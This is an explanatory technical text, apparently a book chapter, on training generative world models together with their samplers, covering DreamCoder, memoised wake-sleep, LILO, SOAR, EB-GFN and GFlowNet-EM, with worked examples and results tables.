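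Training on one domain typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In another experiment, DreamCoder started from little more than the 1959 version of the language Lisp and was given 20 basic programming tasks. It solved all 20 and reinvented much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, which took five days on 64 processors, or about a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues switched off the recognition network for this run because 20 tasks were too few to train it, so the result is evidence for library learning but not for joint training.

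### Why a wrong guess does less harm

In the original wake-sleep algorithm, the world model trains on whatever the sampler draws. DreamCoder doesn't store programs that fail the examples, because their likelihood is zero, so they can't influence the library. Bad guesses from the network only slow the search, though time may run out before it reaches the right program.

The check is weaker when a program only makes the data more or less probable, as with text patterns. Given examples such as -00:16:05.9, DreamCoder inferred a pattern that also generates -00:93:53.2, which is not a valid time because its minutes exceed 59.

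Even the strict check covers only the examples provided. A program could pass by listing those examples with their answers, and only the prior's preference for short programs would count against it. Newer systems have the same limitation. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), language-model agents write Python models of interactive puzzles and replay their past moves through them. A model that matches those moves may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met.

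Another gap is that unsolved tasks contribute nothing to the library. Its routines come from the tasks that were easiest at the start, and each routine takes probability away from programs that don't use it. Early successes can therefore make a different kind of solution harder to find, and checking the stored programs won't reveal this, because they all work. Ellis and colleagues advise choosing tasks that range from easy to hard and share the same useful abstractions. Easy list problems, for example, wouldn't prepare the system for hard graph problems. Scientists can't arrange for the open problems in their field to meet this condition.

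### Memoised wake-sleep

Reweighted wake-sleep throws its explanations away after each update. If only a few programs out of a vast number explain an observation, the sampler has to find them again on every visit. Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, gave each observation a memory containing the best M programs found for it so far. Each visit to an observation has four steps:

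1. The network proposes some new programs.
2. The current world model scores these and the stored programs, and the best M become the new memory.
3. The algorithm draws one program from the memory in proportion to its score.
4. The world model trains to make that program and the observation more probable, and the network trains to predict the program from the observation.

Hewitt and colleagues proved that weighting the M stored programs by their scores gives the memory the lowest reverse KL divergence from the posterior that those programs allow. Replacing one of them with a higher-scoring program lowers the divergence further, so poor proposals can't make the memory worse while θ is fixed. When θ changes, the algorithm scores the stored programs again. Updates to the memory and world model both improve the ELBO. The method converges to a local optimum if the network always gives the best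 programs at least some minimum probability, a guarantee that reweighted wake-sleep lacks.

An experiment with cellular automata shows what the memory prevents. In each 64 × 64 image, a hidden rule set every pixel from three neighbours in the previous column, and noise then flipped 2% of the pixels. The system had to infer a rule for each image and one noise level for all images. If the sampler proposes a wrong rule that mispredicts 12% of the pixels, the world model can best fit the pixels under that rule by raising its noise level to 12%. This weakens the penalty for wrong rules, because each mispredicted pixel then divides the likelihood by only about 7, compared with 49 at 2% noise.

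The table gives the distance between the learned and true noise levels, so lower is better. K is the number of programs scored per update. In the hard version, each pixel depends on five neighbours.

| Method | Easy, K = 2 | Easy, K = 10 | Hard, K = 2 | Hard, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted wake-sleep | 0.74 | 0.09 | 10.27 | 2.43 |
| VIMCO | 1.31 | 0.37 | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| Memoised wake-sleep | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.75 |

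The memory helps only if a few programs hold most of the posterior probability. In a clustering test at K = 2, its improvement in KL divergence over the better of the other two methods fell from 10.26 to 0.07 as greater overlap between clusters made more explanations plausible. Averaging over theories matters most when many explanations are plausible. The memory also starts empty for each new observation, and it can lose a correct program that scores badly while the world model is still wrong, in which case the network has to find that program again.

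### Language models as program guessers

DreamCoder's network starts out untrained, so the system spends much of its search rediscovering things that any programmer knows. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a language model that proposes programs from a written description of each task, alongside a search like DreamCoder's. It also used a much faster program, Stitch, to compress the solutions into routines. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. All the systems had access to the task descriptions.

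| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed routines | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named routines | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (search and named routines) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

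Giving the language model a library made it perform worse, partly because Stitch labels its routines with names like "fn_42". Having a language model write proper names and descriptions recovered some of the lost performance. With search included, the library clearly raised the average only for drawings, where LILO's results varied widely between runs. LILO does improve on DreamCoder in one way that matters for joint training, by rebuilding the library from the base language in every round so that it can drop poor routines it learned early.

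*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) trained the guesser but kept the programming language fixed. Its system, SOAR, writes Python programs for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves another puzzle, whose answers are the grids the program produces. SOAR relabels failed programs this way and trains on them, much as DreamCoder trains on dreams. With SOAR, a seven-billion-parameter model went from solving 14.25% of the test puzzles to 36.25%, and five models together solved 52%. Each round took 6,000 attempts per puzzle, and the solutions to solved puzzles became less varied over the rounds.

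Newer language models need far fewer attempts. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct programs for 361 of 392 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with five attempts at each. It wrote them in a specialised language that was shown to it through worked examples, and the researchers kept the shortest correct program for each puzzle.

Language models have also improved the search for equations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), they proposed formulas for physical systems, and the researchers discarded any that failed to run properly. The results were much more accurate than those of PySR, a leading program that evolves formulas without a language model. Some of these systems apply knowledge from one problem to another, as DreamCoder does with its library. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*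 (2026) describes LaSR, which guides its search with concepts that a language model has put into words. RESTART reuses successful parts of formulas on related problems, according to *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026).

It is less clear how much a learned library adds once a language model guesses the programs. The developer ctpang built a DreamCoder-inspired system for ARC that saves programs in a library for use on harder puzzles. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $2.56 per puzzle, and 26.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). TheoryCoder-2, the system in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), uses a language model to write abstract actions for planning and collects them in a library across a series of environments.

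But a growing library may go largely unused. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the logs of LEGO-Prover, which uses a language model to build a library of lemmas for mathematical proofs. Few lemmas appeared in more than one proof, and none in more than two. DreamCoder adds a routine only if it reduces the combined length of the library and the known solutions, so the routine usually has to be used more than once. Systems in which a language model writes helper functions as it works, such as the GPT-5.2 program writer in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), have no such requirement.

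## EB-GFN: training an energy function and a GFlowNet together

The world models in wake-sleep and DreamCoder consist of probabilities that sum to one by construction. An energy-based model drops this requirement. It is any function E_θ(x) that takes an object x and returns a number, the energy, which should be low for plausible objects. The score of x is exp(−E_θ(x)), and its probability is

p_θ(x) = exp(−E_θ(x)) / Z_θ, where Z_θ = Σ_x exp(−E_θ(x)).

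Here x is the data itself, such as an image or a string of bits, and there is no hidden explanation z. The sampler therefore has to generate whole objects rather than explanations of given ones. The energy can be any neural network with a single output, but the normalizing constant Z_θ now depends on θ, so changing the score of one object changes the probability of every other object.

*Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Malkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced EB-GFN, a method that trains an energy function and a GFlowNet from scratch, using each to help train the other.

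### Why an energy function needs negative samples

Training should make the data probable, so it should reduce −log p_θ(x) = E_θ(x) + log Z_θ. The gradient of the second term is

∇_θ log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) Σ_x′ exp(−E_θ(x′)) · (−∇_θ E_θ(x′)).

Each term in this sum carries the weight exp(−E_θ(x′))/Z_θ, which is just p_θ(x′), so the sum is an average over the model's own distribution. The full gradient is therefore

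∇_θ (−log p_θ(x)) = ∇_θ E_θ(x) − the average of ∇_θ E_θ(x′) over x′ drawn from p_θ.

A step against this gradient lowers the energy of the observed x and raises the energy of objects the model would generate, called negative samples. If every object has its own adjustable energy, the two effects cancel only when the model gives each object the same probability as it has in the data.

Lowering the energy of the data is easy because the data are already available, but negative samples are hard to get because they must come from p_θ, which changes with every training step. This is the same loop between world model and sampler that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes as a circular dependence.

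Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence, from 2002, reduces the computation needed to get negative samples. It starts an MCMC chain at a real observation, runs it for a few steps, often only one, and uses the result as the negative sample. A later variant continues the chains from one update to the next instead of restarting them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Dai and Du (2026), shows that most ways of training energy functions follow the same formula and differ mainly in where the negative samples come from. Short chains that start at the data stay near the data. If the energy function is also low in a region far from the data, the chains rarely go there, so training rarely corrects it. The model can then put much of its probability on objects that look nothing like the data.

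A learned sampler could in principle reach any part of the sample space. According to Dai and Du, it is the only one of these sources of negative samples that training brings closer to p_θ, but it makes the optimisation problem harder. *Learning Discrete Energy-based Models via Auxiliary-variable Local Exploration* (2020) notes that such a sampler is difficult to learn for discrete data. Its method, ALOE, learns to propose rough samples and then edit them. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) suggested using a GFlowNet as the sampler and interleaving its updates with those of the energy function. It also considered sharing parameters between the two. EB-GFN interleaves the updates but uses separate networks for the energy function and the sampler.

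### The training loop

Each object in EB-GFN is a string of D binary entries, for example the black and white pixels of an image. The GFlowNet begins with every entry blank. Its forward policy repeatedly picks a blank entry and fills it with 0 or 1, and its backward policy erases entries one at a time. One round of training goes as follows:

1. With probability α, the forward policy builds an object from nothing. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a training example and the backward policy erases it completely, which gives a path that ends in real data.
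2. The sampler's parameters φ take one gradient step on the trajectory balance loss for that path, with exp(−E_θ(x)) as the reward.
3. The algorithm picks a training example x. The backward policy erases K of its entries, and the forward policy fills them in again to produce x′.
4. An acceptance rule either keeps x′ or replaces it with x.
5. The energy's parameters θ take one gradient step that lowers E_θ(x) and raises E_θ(x′). After a rejection the two terms cancel, and θ stays where it is.

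The paths from real data in step 1 matter most early in training, when the forward policy rarely produces realistic samples. Without them, the sampler might take a long time to learn that the energy near the data has fallen.

Steps 3 and 4 are the back-and-forth proposal. With K = 1, the negative sample differs from a real observation in at most one entry, much as in contrastive divergence. With K = D, the backward policy erases the whole observation, so x′ is a fresh sample from the GFlowNet. Zhang and colleagues increased K steadily from 1 to D in most of their experiments, so early negative samples stayed close to the data, and the energy function depended fully on the sampler only after the sampler had been trained for a while.

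### When to accept a proposal

Let τ be the stretch of path that leads from the partly erased object back to x, and τ′ the stretch that leads from the same partly erased object to x′. The probability of the move from x to x′ along these stretches is P_B(τ | x) P_F(τ′), and the probability of the opposite move is P_B(τ′ | x′) P_F(τ). The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Dai and Du give in general form, then accepts x′ with probability

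min( 1, [ exp(−E_θ(x′)) P_B(τ′ | x′) P_F(τ) ] / [ exp(−E_θ(x)) P_B(τ | x) P_F(τ′) ] ).

Z_θ cancels, so the rule depends only on the two energies and the sampler's probabilities. For example, suppose the two-bit strings "11" and "10" have scores of 3 and 1, and we erase the second bit of "11". A correct sampler would refill it with 1 three times in four, but suppose ours does so only half the time. The erasure probabilities cancel, so the ratio for moving to "10" is (1 × ½) / (3 × ½), or one third. The rule therefore rejects two thirds of these proposals, which corrects for the sampler proposing "10" too often. If the sampler had the correct probabilities, the ratio would be (1 × ¾) / (3 × ¼) = 1.

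Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds in general: the rule accepts every proposal from a perfect GFlowNet. The reason is short. Trajectory balance holds on the complete path to x and on the complete path to x′, and the two paths are identical up to the partly erased object. Dividing one equation by the other removes Z and the shared part, leaving

exp(−E_θ(x)) P_B(τ | x) P_F(τ′) = exp(−E_θ(x′)) P_B(τ′ | x′) P_F(τ),

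so the ratio in the rule is exactly one. A perfect GFlowNet thus redraws K entries at once from their correct joint distribution given the rest. Doing this directly would mean scoring all 2^K ways of filling them in, over a million for K = 20.

The acceptance formula in the 2022 paper inverts the ratio of path probabilities, and two later papers repeat the error. The inverted formula contradicts the paper's theorem, because it would make a perfect GFlowNet accept x′ with probability min(1, (R(x′)/R(x))²), where R is the reward. The form above agrees with the proof.

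### A state that the sampler never visits

A sampler whose proposals are always accepted can still be imperfect. For example, a world might have three states, a, b and c, and the energy function might currently give each an energy of zero. Each state then has a score of 1, so the true Z is 3 and the model gives each state a probability of one third. In the data, half the observations are a, half are b, and c never occurs.

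When each state has its own adjustable energy, the gradient for a state is its share of the data minus its share of the negative samples. With correct negative samples, the gradient is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for a and for b, and −1/3 for c. A training step would then correctly lower the energies of a and b and raise the energy of c.

Suppose the sampler produces a and b with probability 1/2 each, never produces c, and estimates the partition function as Z_φ = 2.

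| State | Score | Share of data | Model | Sampler | Correct gradient | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

The negative samples match the data exactly, so the energy function gets a gradient of zero and stops learning. The sampler also stops learning, because its loss is zero on every path it takes. Each state is one action away from the start, so the backward probability is 1, and the trajectory balance loss for a is (log(2 × 0.5 / 1))² = 0. The loss for b is also zero, and the sampler never takes the path to c. The model gives each observation a probability of one third, but the estimate using Z_φ = 2 is one half, the best that any model could do on these data.

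Neither of EB-GFN's safeguards helps here. Backward paths from the data start at a or b, because c isn't in the data. They would reveal that a sampler had dropped b, but not that the model puts probability where the data have none. The acceptance ratio between a and b is one, so the acceptance rule accepts every proposal, just as it would for a perfect GFlowNet. Because c is never proposed, the rule can neither reject nor favour it.

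An off-policy visit to c does expose the error, because the sampler gives c zero probability and the loss is therefore infinite. A neural network would normally leave some small probability, say 0.001, which would make the loss (log(2 × 0.001 / 1))², or about 39. A gradient step on this loss makes c more probable. If such visits continue, the sampler's probability for each state approaches one third and Z_φ approaches 3. The negative samples then include c, so training the energy function raises c's energy and moves the model towards the data.

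A long chain could also reveal the error if the sampler proposed c one time in a thousand. Metropolis–Hastings would make up for the rare proposals by accepting the move to c and then rejecting nearly all proposals to leave, so the chain would stay at c for about 500 steps. But EB-GFN takes only one step from a real observation for each update, so c's share of the negative samples would be 0.001 instead of one third.

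A few random choices solve the problem when there are only three states, but 32 binary entries give more than four billion possible objects, so random choices run into the same difficulty as with causal graphs. Zhang and colleagues hope the sampler will reach such states by generalising from the modes it has already found.

Unlike in the harvest example, the world model does not learn the sampler's omission here. It keeps giving c a third of the probability, and nothing in training lowers that share. A better sampling method, applied later to the same energy function, would produce c a third of the time.

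### Recovering a known energy function

Zhang and colleagues first tested EB-GFN on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. It consists of spins on a grid, each +1 or −1. Its energy is −xᵀJx, where x is the vector of spins and the matrix J holds the coupling strength between each pair. In the true matrix, each spin interacts only with its four neighbours on the grid, all with the same strength σ. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from the true model and asked each method to recover J without telling it that there was a grid, so on a 10 × 10 grid any of the 4,950 pairs of spins might interact.

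The two baselines drew their negative samples with MCMC, using 100 steps per update. One used Gibbs sampling, which redraws one spin at a time, and the other used Gibbs-With-Gradients, which uses the gradient of the energy to choose which spin to flip. Both got the same scores. The measure is the negative logarithm of the root-mean-square error in J, so higher is better, and an increase of 0.7 means half the error. The table includes a re-run by Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues (2025) in *gfnx*, a software library for GFlowNets, and the score for guessing that every coupling is zero, calculated from the definition.

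| Coupling σ | Both baselines, 2022 | EB-GFN, 2022 | EB-GFN, 2025 re-run | All couplings zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.93 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.48 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.26 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.72 | 2.3 |
| −0.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 3.79 | 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.98 | 3.1 |

In the 2022 results, EB-GFN's error was less than a third of the baselines' when the coupling was weak (σ = 0.1). At σ = 0.3 and above it had no advantage, and at 0.5 all three methods did no better than a matrix of zeros. Strong positive couplings make nearly all the spins in a sample point the same way, so the samples contain little information about which spins are neighbours.

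In the re-run, the large gain at σ = 0.1 has mostly gone, and the score at −0.1 is about that of the all-zero matrix, but the scores for strong couplings are better than any from 2022. Tiapkin and colleagues consider their scores in line with the 2022 baselines, though not with the exact figures for EB-GFN. The disagreement matters most for the negative couplings, which favour checkerboard patterns with many modes, because Zhang and colleagues had taken their gains there as evidence that GFlowNets are good at finding separate modes.

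The 2022 scores also benefit from a stopping rule that a scientist couldn't use to learn an unknown J. For every method, the researchers stopped training when the error against the true J was lowest.

### Shapes and images

The second set of tests used seven patterns of points in the plane, such as two spirals, two moons and a checkerboard. The researchers encoded each point as 32 bits, which preserves the pattern but makes it hard to recognise. They compared EB-GFN with MCMC and with two versions of ALOE, one with a sampler of similar size and one with a sampler about 32 times larger.

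EB-GFN had the lowest negative log-likelihood on six of the seven patterns, though usually by a small margin. On the spirals it scored 20.050, against 20.062 for the large ALOE. Its lead was clearer on the checkerboard, at 20.696 against 21.142. On moons the small ALOE scored lower (19.287 against 19.732), but its samples were far worse. EB-GFN also had the lowest maximum mean discrepancy, a direct measure of how much the samples differed from real ones, on four patterns. The large ALOE had the lowest on the spirals and on a pattern of eight clusters, and MCMC had the lowest on the circles.

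These scores describe the sampler's output. If joint training had worked perfectly, the energy function would define the same distribution, and the two were very close in likelihood. But on the checkerboard, samples that MCMC drew from the energy function had a discrepancy of 9.138, compared with 1.206 for the GFlowNet's samples. The MCMC chains may have had trouble moving between squares, or the GFlowNet may have matched the data better than the energy function it was trained to sample from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a GFlowNet can do well with a mediocre reward because its network has useful inductive biases. This is helpful for generating images, but in a scientist AI it would mean that the sampler's answers no longer followed from the theory scores meant to justify them.

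With K = D from the start, the sampler's training loss quickly diverged on the moons and the checkerboard. Leaving out the backward paths did much less harm, raising the negative log-likelihood on moons from 19.732 to 19.746. On handwritten digits, a harder problem, removing either the growing K or the backward paths made training diverge.

The tests used four black-and-white image datasets: Omniglot handwritten characters, silhouettes of objects, and two versions of the MNIST digits. The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

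| Images | Gibbs | Gibbs-With-Gradients | EB-GFN | EB-GFN, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 133.92 | 114.96 | 112.59 | 104.88 |
| Silhouettes | 475.55 | 188.82 | 185.57 | 174.48 |
| Static MNIST | 173.61 | 99.36 | 102.43 | 89.48 |
| Dynamic MNIST | 162.25 | 108.29 | 105.75 | 88.76 |

In the main comparison, EB-GFN did better than Gibbs-With-Gradients on three of the four datasets and worse on static MNIST. The last column comes from a follow-up that added layer normalisation, a common way of stabilising a network, to the sampler only. The improvement was larger than the original differences between the two methods and put EB-GFN ahead on all four datasets. As in Bornschein and Bengio's experiments, much depended on the design of the sampler. These experiments are small by the standards of 2026. The energy function had three hidden layers of 256 units, partly because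 training a larger network with the Gibbs-With-Gradients baseline would have taken two weeks.

### Learning an object and its label together

EB-GFN learns its reward and its sampler together, but many applications of GFlowNets learn the reward first and then hold it fixed. In *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions*, Ekbote, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed how a fixed, learned reward can go wrong. They trained a classifier to tell which of two moon-shaped clusters a point belongs to, then trained one GFlowNet per moon with the classifier's confidence as the reward. The GFlowNets produced noisy points that did not resemble either moon. They explain that neural classifiers tend to be overconfident away from their training data, so the reward was wrong even though the GFlowNets had learned it correctly.

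The alternative is a joint energy function E_θ(x, y) over an object and its label, with a GFlowNet that generates the object and then the label. The training loop is the one from EB-GFN. When the sampler produces an output in a region without data, that output becomes a negative sample and training raises the energy there. This worked on the two moons dataset. The loop is useful because the sampler finds places where the world model's score is too high, and training then corrects them. A classifier trained once and then frozen cannot be corrected this way. But the correction reaches only the places the sampler visits, so the error at state c would remain here as well.

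The joint method was also applied to antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill microbes. The data included 3,219 peptides with this property and 4,611 without it. In a single round of training, the joint method's best 100 peptides scored 0.858 on average, compared with 0.753 for those from an ordinary GFlowNet, and were about twice as diverse.

A longer experiment ran for ten rounds. In each round, the method proposed 1,000 peptides, an oracle scored them, and the scores became new training data. Diversity is the average distance between the best 100 peptides, and novelty is their distance from the original data.

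| Method | Score | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy and GFlowNet | 0.922 | 31.8 | 24.3 |
| GFlowNet with separate reward | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| DynaPPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

The joint method scored slightly lower than the alternative but produced much more diverse peptides. That trade-off can be worthwhile in drug discovery, because a promising peptide may later fail for reasons the score doesn't cover. The result is weaker evidence that the method samples in proportion to the score, since a method can produce a diverse top 100 and still get the proportions wrong.

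### Energy functions and learned samplers since then

Researchers are still working on both problems, missed modes and a sampler that falls behind. In their 2026 tutorial, Dai and Du write the joint problem as a game over the evidence lower bound. Here, with exp(−E_θ(x)) as the score, that is a lower bound on log Z_θ. In the three-state example, the bound is log 2, while log Z_θ is log 3. The sampler is trained to raise the bound, and the energy function is trained against it. If the sampler lags behind, training the energy function can improve the estimated likelihood without improving the real one.

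Making changes more gradual can help the sampler keep up. *Diverse Policy Optimization for Structured Action Space* (2023) alternates between training an energy function and a GFlowNet in reinforcement learning. The energy comes from estimates of how good each action is, which keep changing during training. The method computes part of the trajectory balance loss with a slowly updated copy of the sampler, a common way to stabilise training in reinforcement learning.

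Other work revises the sampler's output before using it. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) runs MCMC starting from a learned generator's samples, then trains the generator on the revised samples. This would help where the generator is slightly wrong, but it would reach a state like c only if the chain could get there from a or b.

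*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) changes the energy function instead. Its negative samples come from short chains that follow the slope of the energy with added noise. According to the paper, the resulting bias is largest when the chains fail to reach the model's low-energy regions, so an extra loss shapes the energy to make the chains end in diverse, low-energy regions. This makes sense for images, but a world model trained this way might rank theories that are easy to find above theories that are well supported. Bengio and colleagues expected a similar bias against theories that require a lot of computation.

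Another option is to train only one of the two parts. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) lists EB-GFN and ALOE as methods that learn a discrete energy jointly with its sampler. Its own method keeps a pretrained sampler's proposals fixed and learns only the energy that decides which of them to accept. The sampler then no longer has to keep up with a changing energy, but the system depends on the fixed proposals to cover everything that matters.

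Better samplers would help with any of these routes. In *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) write that neural samplers for discrete objects are still prone to mode collapse. Their method, DIG-IN, substantially reduces it on Ising models and on Potts models, in which each site can take more than two values. It handles up to 2,500 sites, compared with 100 spins in the EB-GFN experiments. However, the energy in these DIG-IN tests is known in advance, which removes the hardest part of joint training. He, Blessing and colleagues also used DIG-IN to choose actions in 20 control tasks, where it did better than the other kinds of policy they tried. These tasks are closer to joint training, because in this form of reinforcement learning the energy changes as the system learns.

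## GFlowNet-EM: training a latent variable model and its posterior sampler together

EB-GFN learns to score and generate whole objects, but it doesn't explain them. GFlowNet-EM, the method of Hu and colleagues, brings back the hidden explanation z. Its world model consists of a prior p_θ(z) and a likelihood p_θ(x | z). Its sampler is a GFlowNet that takes an observation x and builds an explanation for it piece by piece. The reward for a finished explanation is

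R(z | x) = p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z),

so a perfect sampler would draw explanations from the posterior. Unlike an energy function, this world model needs no negative samples, but it does need good explanations of real data, and those have to come from the sampler.

GFlowNet-EM aims at the whole posterior, which is closer to what a scientist AI would do than DreamCoder's search for one good program per task. Unlike a wake-sleep sampler, a GFlowNet can also learn from explanations produced by any source.

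### One round of training

The basic algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick an observation x from the data.
2. Let the sampler build an explanation z, with some extra randomness for exploration.
3. Compute the trajectory balance loss on that path, with R(z | x) as the reward, and take one gradient step on the sampler's parameters φ.
4. Update a moving average of this loss. If the average is above a threshold, go back to step 1.
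5. Otherwise, draw a fresh explanation without the extra randomness, and take one gradient step on θ that raises log( p_θ(z) p_θ(x | z) ).

Steps 1 to 3 are the E-step and step 5 is the M-step. Step 5 leaves out exploration because training the world model on a random explanation would make that explanation more probable, even if it is bad. The sampler can learn from random explanations because its training compares them with their rewards.

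If the sampler could reach zero loss after every M-step, the procedure would be exact expectation-maximisation. A network of limited size can't do that in reasonable time, so Hu and colleagues use the moving average as a rough indicator of how well the sampler matches the posterior. When M-steps change the posterior a lot, the loss rises, and the world model stays fixed until the sampler catches up.

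In the GFlowNet-EM grammar experiments, the threshold on the average loss fell steadily from 6 to 3 over 10,000 steps, because the posterior tends to get easier to model as training goes on. Neither value is strict. The loss is the square of a logarithm, so the two sides of the balance equation typically differ by a factor of about 12 when the average loss is 6, and by a factor of about 6 when it is 3.

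### Keeping the sampler close to a moving posterior

Hu and colleagues add four techniques to this basic loop.

The sampler can explore by replacing some of its choices with uniformly random ones, or by flattening its probabilities by raising them to a power below one and rescaling. With a power of one half, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

The sub-trajectory loss gives the sampler feedback on parts of a path. Trajectory balance produces a single number for a complete path, so it doesn't show which of the choices was wrong. The sub-trajectory version also learns a flow F(s) for each half-built object s, which estimates the total reward that should pass through it. For a stretch of the path from s_i to s_j, the loss is

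L = ( log( F(s_i) · P_F / ( F(s_j) · P_B ) ) )²,

where P_F and P_B are the products of the forward and backward probabilities along the stretch. At the start of the path, F is the estimate of Z, and at the end it is the reward, so the longest stretch gives back trajectory balance. The sampler trains on the average over all stretches. Parsing a 20-word sentence takes 19 steps, which gives 190 stretches.

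In a grammar, the score of a tree is a product with one factor for each rule, so a half-built tree has a partial score. The "forward-looking" form of the loss starts from that partial score, and the network only has to learn how the flow differs from it. Hu and colleagues also tie the final flow to the reward, which is essential. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025), da Silva, Alves and colleagues proved that a forward-looking sampler without this condition can reach zero loss and still draw objects in the wrong proportions. They suspect that some published experiments had this fault.

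The sleep phase trains the sampler on samples from the generative model, as in wake-sleep. Because a GFlowNet can usually build the same tree in several orders, Hu and colleagues draw one order from the backward policy and train the forward policy to follow it.

Finally, a short MCMC chain can improve an explanation after the sampler draws it. The chain uses the back-and-forth proposal from EB-GFN, whose acceptance rule corrects for explanations the sampler produces too often. The grammar experiments used ten MCMC steps.

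### A mixture with a known answer

In the first experiment, the posterior is small enough to compute exactly. The data are points in the plane from four large clusters, each made up of four smaller clusters, or "petals", at known positions around its centre. A point's explanation consists of its large cluster and its petal, and the world model has to learn only where the four centres are.

A point between two clusters might belong to the top left petal of one or the top right petal of the other. A factorised sampler can't represent this because it chooses the cluster and the petal independently. The factorised sampler in the harvest example had the same limitation.

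The table shows the average log-likelihood per point over 20 runs, so higher is better.

| Method | Log-likelihood | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True centres | −5.62 | 0.01 |
| GFlowNet-EM | −5.77 | 0.48 |
| Exact EM | −5.79 | 0.74 |
| EM with a factorised posterior | −7.26 | 1.12 |

GFlowNet-EM and exact EM differ by far less than the variation between runs. The factorised method did much worse, giving a typical point about a quarter of the probability that exact EM gave it. Its world model had the same form, but the restriction on its sampler was enough to put the centres in the wrong places.

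The GFlowNet took 1,000 gradient steps for each step of the world model, so it had plenty of time to adapt to each change. Hu and colleagues also tried the loss threshold and random actions, but these made almost no difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a flexible sampler helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the sampler can adapt when the reward changes quickly.

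### Learning a grammar from sentences

The second experiment is harder and more like theory-building. It uses the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences for which linguists have drawn parse trees. The system receives only the sentences, up to 20 words long, and has to learn a grammar that makes them probable. The explanation of a sentence is its parse tree.

A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary tree shapes, not counting the ways to label the branches with the grammar's 30 phrase symbols. The GFlowNet starts with the row of words and repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces under a labelled parent until a single tree remains. The grammar also has 60 symbols for word classes, like "noun", which the GFlowNet doesn't have to sample because summing over them exactly takes little compute.

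In a context-free grammar, the probability of a rule depends only on the symbol it expands, so an efficient algorithm can sum over all trees exactly or draw trees from the exact posterior. This allows two strong baselines for GFlowNet-EM. "Marginalisation" trains the grammar on the exact sum. "Exact sampling" is EM with trees from the true posterior, so it shows roughly what GFlowNet-EM would achieve with a perfect sampler. A third baseline samples trees using 1,000 MCMC steps with random changes.

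The table gives the negative log-likelihood per word on sentences kept out of training, measured in nats (natural-log units). Lower is better, and 5.70 nats is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 300 equally likely words. The F1 score measures how well the phrases in the learned trees match those marked by linguists, where 100 is a perfect match. All figures are averages over five runs.

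| Grammar | Method | Nats per word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Marginalisation | 5.61 | 39.5 |
| Context-free | Exact sampling | 5.74 | 31.2 |
| Context-free | MCMC | 5.88 | 22.3 |
| Context-free | GFlowNet-EM | 5.70 | 34.9 |
| Context-free | GFlowNet-EM with tree-shape prior | 5.79 | 48.4 |
| Not context-free | MCMC | – | 19.0 |
| Not context-free | GFlowNet-EM | at most 5.46 | 38.7 |

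A learned sampler did clearly better than MCMC and at least as well as exact sampling, though its lead of 0.04 over exact sampling is too small to mean much. In a separate set of runs with the same threshold schedule, GFlowNet-EM scored 5.76. Marginalisation scored better than exact sampling. Because the two have the same average gradient, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to marginalisation's much less noisy updates.

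The tree-shape prior is an energy function trained on the shapes of the linguists' trees. Hu and colleagues multiplied it into the reward and faded it out over 10,000 steps, so it mainly influenced early training. The prior raised the F1 score to 48.4, but the sample parses show that the sampler had collapsed to trees that always branch to the right. English mostly branches to the right, so such trees agree fairly well with the linguists' trees regardless of the sentence, and the higher score is weak evidence of a better theory of English.

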